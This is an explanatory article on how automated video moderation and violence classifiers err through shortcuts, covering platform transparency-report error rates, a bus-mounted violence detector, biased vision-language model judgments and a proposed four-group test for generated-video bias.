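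Internal Facebook documents, which the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, also show that Facebook's tools labelled cockfights as a car crash, and livestreams by mass shooters as paintball games or a trip through a carwash, according to Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021). Paintball videos and some videos of shootings share a view along a raised gun, so a classifier that relied on that view could confuse them. The other errors are harder to explain. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* reports that the confusion between cockfights and car crashes puzzled Facebook's own researchers for weeks. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to be able to infer the cause from the wrong label alone.

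Both companies have probably replaced these classifiers since. The cases are also a selected sample, because people whose videos are wrongly removed may complain in public, while assault videos that a classifier misses may never be noticed. Nobody can calculate a false-positive rate for robot fights without knowing how many stayed online.

### Error rates in transparency reports

Newer figures come from the companies' own reports. Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* and Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* give TikTok's worldwide numbers, which cover only videos. For the European Union, TikTok (2025) gives an accuracy figure for the first half of the year, and Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* gives one for the second half. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*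 introduced a measure of how many of Meta's removals were correct.

| Report | Removals | Published measure of error |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, worldwide, July to September 2025 | 204.5 million videos | 8.95 million reinstated |
| TikTok, worldwide, October to December 2025 | 175.3 million videos | 8.36 million reinstated |
| TikTok, EU, January to June 2025 | 27.8 million items | 99.2% accuracy |
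| TikTok, EU, July to December 2025 | 112 million items | 97.6% of automated decisions accurate |
| Facebook, July to September 2025 | Under 1% of all content | Over 90% of removals correct |
| Instagram, July to September 2025 | Under 1% of all content | Over 87% of removals correct |

The number of videos TikTok reinstated was 4.4% of the number it removed in the third quarter and 4.8% in the fourth. Automated systems made 91% and 87% of the removals in those quarters, but the totals don't show how many of the reinstated videos those systems had removed. The totals also leave out any mistakes that nobody reviewed.

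The fall from 99.2% to 97.6% in the EU is not evidence that TikTok's classifiers got worse, because the later figure covers only automated decisions and the later total includes comments for the first time. Meta's percentages combine text, pictures and video, and include decisions made by both people and programs. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the company's rate of mistakes in the last quarter of 2025 as consistent, except that the number of false positives rose by over 100%. Either one faulty classifier or small changes to many classifiers could cause such a rise.

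Even a perfectly measured overall rate could hide a severe shortcut. TikTok's fourth-quarter removals were about 0.5% of uploads, which implies some 35 billion uploads. Suppose that one in 100,000 of those had shown robot combat and that a classifier had wrongly removed all 350,000, a false-positive rate of 100% for robot combat. If TikTok later reinstated all of these extra removals, the reinstated share of removals would rise only from 4.8% to 5.0%.

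The European Commission explains that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). A common format makes companies easier to compare, but detecting a shortcut requires separate error rates for videos with and without the suspected cue.

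Appeals don't fill this gap. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested through internal appeals. Users presumably contest the decisions that seem most clearly wrong, so the error rate among all decisions could be far lower.

Independent reviewers have trouble getting the material. Appeals Centre Europe, a body that settles disputes between users and platforms, received no content from YouTube and could decide only 29 of 343 eligible cases, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. Overall, the centre overturned the platform's decision in more than three quarters of its rulings. But that figure includes rulings made in the user's favour because the platform had sent nothing to review, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's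 First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

The reason given for removing a video can also hint at a shortcut. The robot builders could say their videos had been confused with animal fights only because YouTube's notices named the rule. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, has filed a complaint alleging that YouTube systematically fails to give adequate reasons for its decisions.

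Companies could test for shortcuts with data they already collect. In 2021, according to Ars Technica, Facebook estimated its tools' performance by running them on a sample of posts and having human moderators judge the results. Grouping the videos in such a sample by amount of movement or by setting would give a false-positive rate for each group, which the public reports lack.

### A violence detector on a city bus

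Gallo's doctoral thesis, *Real-Time Violent Action Detection in Urban Buses Environment* (2026), describes a smaller deployment with six ceiling cameras and a computer on board a 13-metre bus. Once a second, a 3D convolutional network called X3D scores the last three seconds of video from each camera.

Gallo first trained three networks on public datasets, including RWF-2000, UCF-Crime and Bus Violence, and tested them on clips filmed in a full-size model of the bus. Subtracting the published recall figures from 100% gives these error rates:

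| Network | Fights missed, public / model bus | False positives, public / model bus |
|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 28% / 46% | 23% / 22% |
| R(2+1)D | 30% / 57% | 18% / 18% |
| X3D | 16% / 39% | 9% / 11% |

All three networks missed far more fights in the model bus but raised false alarms about as often as before. X3D's precision still fell from 89% to 57%, because it caught fewer fights and because, judging by the published scores, fights made up only about a fifth of the new clips. These results, like those of the bus tests by Ciampi and colleagues, give little support to the idea that the networks flag any energetic scene.

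Adding clips from the model bus to the training data raised X3D's F1 score from 0.68 to 0.88 on 100 test clips. The test clips show the same interior from the same cameras, so some of that gain could come from learning what this bus looks like.

In 53 trials on the real bus, where actors performed scripted conflicts among ordinary passenger activity, the final system was 86.4% accurate. It detected 81% of the violence, and 84% of its flags were correct. According to the thesis, harmless but energetic events such as celebrations cause errors. Other false alarms came from passengers putting on jackets, holding overhead supports or touching each other playfully, and from crowding as people boarded.

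Gallo attributes the close-range false alarms to high motion energy without hostile intent. That fits a celebration, but the thesis also describes slow arm movements that set off the detector, so the cue may be raised arms rather than the amount of movement. Testing the detector on passengers who slowly reach for a handrail and on passengers who bounce to music with their arms down would help show which cue it uses.

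Distance has an equally ambiguous effect. One fight scored 0.91 for "fight" when filmed from three metres and 0.69 from six metres, but was labelled "no fight" from nine metres. At three times the distance, a person covers about a ninth of the picture area, so the motion energy from their movements falls by roughly the same factor. A network that relied on motion energy would miss the distant fight, but so would one that recognised blows and could no longer make them out. Enlarging the distant figures would restore most of the motion energy but not the detail. If the score recovered, the size of the movement in the picture would be the likelier explanation for the missed fight.

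Scripted trials can't show how often the system would raise a false alarm on ordinary journeys. Six cameras with one decision per second make 21,600 decisions an hour, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 22 false flags. Successive clips share two of their three seconds, so false flags would tend to come in runs and cause fewer separate alarms. The software can also wait for several positive decisions before it alerts anyone, but this delays the alert.

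### Uniforms, girls and playgrounds

Vision-language models can make a different kind of error, describing an event roughly correctly but judging whether it is violent by who is involved or where it happens. *Leveraging Vision Language Models for Understanding and Detecting Violence in Videos* (Avellaneda Gonzalez, Matsukawa and Suzuki, 2025) gives three examples. Video-LLaMA described a police officer subduing and arresting someone but labelled the video non-violent. Video-LLaVA gave the same label to a video of children, whom it described as playing in a safe and controlled environment. BLIP-2's answer was that two girls were fighting but that there was no violence "because they are girls".

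The researchers attribute these answers to biases in the models' training data. The BLIP-2 answer is the clearest case, because it mentioned the fight but gave an irrelevant reason for discounting it. The police example depends more on the definition of violence. The researchers define it as an act that attempts to cause, or results in, pain, injury or damage, which makes the uniform irrelevant, but a platform might reasonably treat an arrest differently from a street assault.

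Three answers are too few to show how often this happens, and a model's stated reason may not be what determined its verdict. A controlled edit would be more convincing. If the model labelled the same arrest "violent" once the officer wore ordinary clothes, the uniform would be the cause of the original verdict.

Avellaneda Gonzalez and colleagues designed VIVID to reduce the problem by retrieving a relevant definition of violence from a database and adding it to the model's instructions. They report that VIVID outperformed other language-model methods on five datasets. Higher accuracy doesn't by itself show that occupation or setting stopped affecting its classifications, and the experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that instructions reduce background bias without removing it.

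VIVID may also favour violence that involves a lot of motion, because it gives the model only the frames with the most optical flow. In a clip where one person holds a knife to another's throat while traffic passes, the selected frames could be the ones with the most traffic.

### When the unsafe examples are generated

Some harm classifiers check the output of video generators. The safety filter in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*, from NVIDIA, works in three steps:

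1. SigLIP, a network trained to match images with text, converts each frame into a list of numbers.
2. A small neural network assigns the frame to one of several classes, some safe and some unsafe.
3. If any frame falls into an unsafe class, the system blocks the whole clip.

Such a filter ignores order. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Temporal Moderation Gap* that checks that ignore order miss harm that exists only in the sequence.

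NVIDIA's team built the training data from frames in its large video collection, which it labelled with a vision-language model, and from videos it generated to cover unusual cases and categories with few examples. People labelled a portion of the data. The team balanced the data to limit both false alarms and misses, but the paper doesn't give the share of generated frames in each class or separate error rates for real and generated video.

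Those shares matter because unsafe scenes are probably rare in a collection mostly of driving, nature and people handling objects. If generated clips were added to make up the shortage, most unsafe examples would be generated and most safe ones real. Smooth textures or other signs of generation would then predict the label "unsafe".

The size of the effect follows from Bayes' rule. If origin and content are independent within each class, the odds that a frame is unsafe are

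odds = odds from content × P(origin | unsafe) / P(origin | safe)

Suppose 70% of the unsafe training frames and 10% of the safe ones are generated. A classifier that makes statistically ideal use of whether a frame is generated or real multiplies the odds of harm by 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 for a generated frame and by 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3 for a real one. If the content of a harmless generated frame alone suggests a 20% chance of harm (odds of 1 to 4), the classifier raises that to 64%, and a 50% threshold would block the frame. If the content of a real violent frame suggests a 70% chance, the classifier lowers that to 44%, and the frame passes.

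If the classifier checks only one generator's output, every frame has the same origin, so its odds rise by the same factor. The ranking doesn't change, and a higher threshold corrects the error. No single threshold can do that on a platform with both real and generated uploads. The classifier might also treat violent clips from a new generator with fainter traces as real footage and lower their scores.

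Khatri and Prabhu did nearly the reverse by training their classifier for a video generator on videos from websites, so their dataset doesn't show how often the classifier would flag harmless generated clips. The dataset may also contain a related shortcut. Its violating class includes animated pornography, while the categories they list for the acceptable class are cooking, sport, education, news and vlogs. If few acceptable clips are animated, the classifier could learn to treat a drawn or synthetic look as a sign of pornography.

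*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave five video generators 392 combinations of a starting image and a text prompt, then used GPT-4o to rate frames from the resulting videos for harm. Average unsafety scores ranged from 17.1 for Gen-3 Turbo to 44.5 for CogVideoX. Because all the clips are generated, the scores can't show whether GPT-4o would rate the same events differently in real footage. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT's safety ratings correlated well with human ratings, but a judge that added ten points to every generated clip's score would correlate just as well.

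### The four-group test

A test for this shortcut needs four groups of clips: harmful and real, harmful and generated, benign and real, benign and generated. The same kinds of event, setting and camera view should occur in the real and generated clips. The tester then compares the share of clips that the classifier flags in each group. Here are invented results for three classifiers:

| Clips flagged | Ignores origin | Treats generation as a sign of harm | Finds generated clips hard to recognise |
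|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, real | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Harmful, generated | 90% | 97% | 70% |
| Benign, real | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Benign, generated | 5% | 25% | 20% |

The second and third classifiers both have a high false-positive rate on generated clips, so that rate alone can't show which one uses the shortcut. Among harmful clips, a classifier that uses generation as a cue for harm flags a larger share of the generated ones than of the real ones, while a classifier that is simply less accurate on generated video flags a smaller share.

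Matching the content is the difficult part. Testers could generate counterparts of real clips, as Park and colleagues did, but generators don't always produce what a prompt describes, so annotators would have to label the clips without knowing their origin. All the files would also need the same length, frame rate and compression, or the test might measure the effect of which corpus each clip came from.

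Reconstructing real clips with a generator's own network, as some image datasets do with pictures, would give a closer match and avoid creating new violent or sexual material. If a classifier scores the reconstructed clips higher than the originals, it is responding to traces left by the network or possibly to lost detail. Testing the classifier on slightly blurred copies of the originals could check for the effect of lost detail. This method would miss a reliance on other signs of generation, such as merging hands or vanishing objects.

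Comparing a classifier's false-positive rates on real and AI-generated video requires fairly large groups of benign clips. If the true rates are 5% for real clips and 10% for generated ones, a test with 100 of each would often fail to show a clear difference. With 400 of each, the expected difference is about 2.7 times its standard error.

For still images, UnsafeBench comes close to this design. Ma and colleagues report that it tests safety classifiers on both real and AI-generated images, and that the classifiers struggled with both. For video, NVIDIA's testers annotated more than 10,000 generated videos, rating several kinds of harm from 1 to 5 and marking where the unsafe content begins and ends. These videos could form the generated half of a similar test, which would also need matched real clips.

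The same four groups could test an AI-generated-video detector for the opposite shortcut. If the generated clips in its training data rarely show violence, because commercial generators block it, the detector could learn to treat violence as a sign that a video is real. It would then miss an AI-generated assault more often than an AI-generated cooking show.
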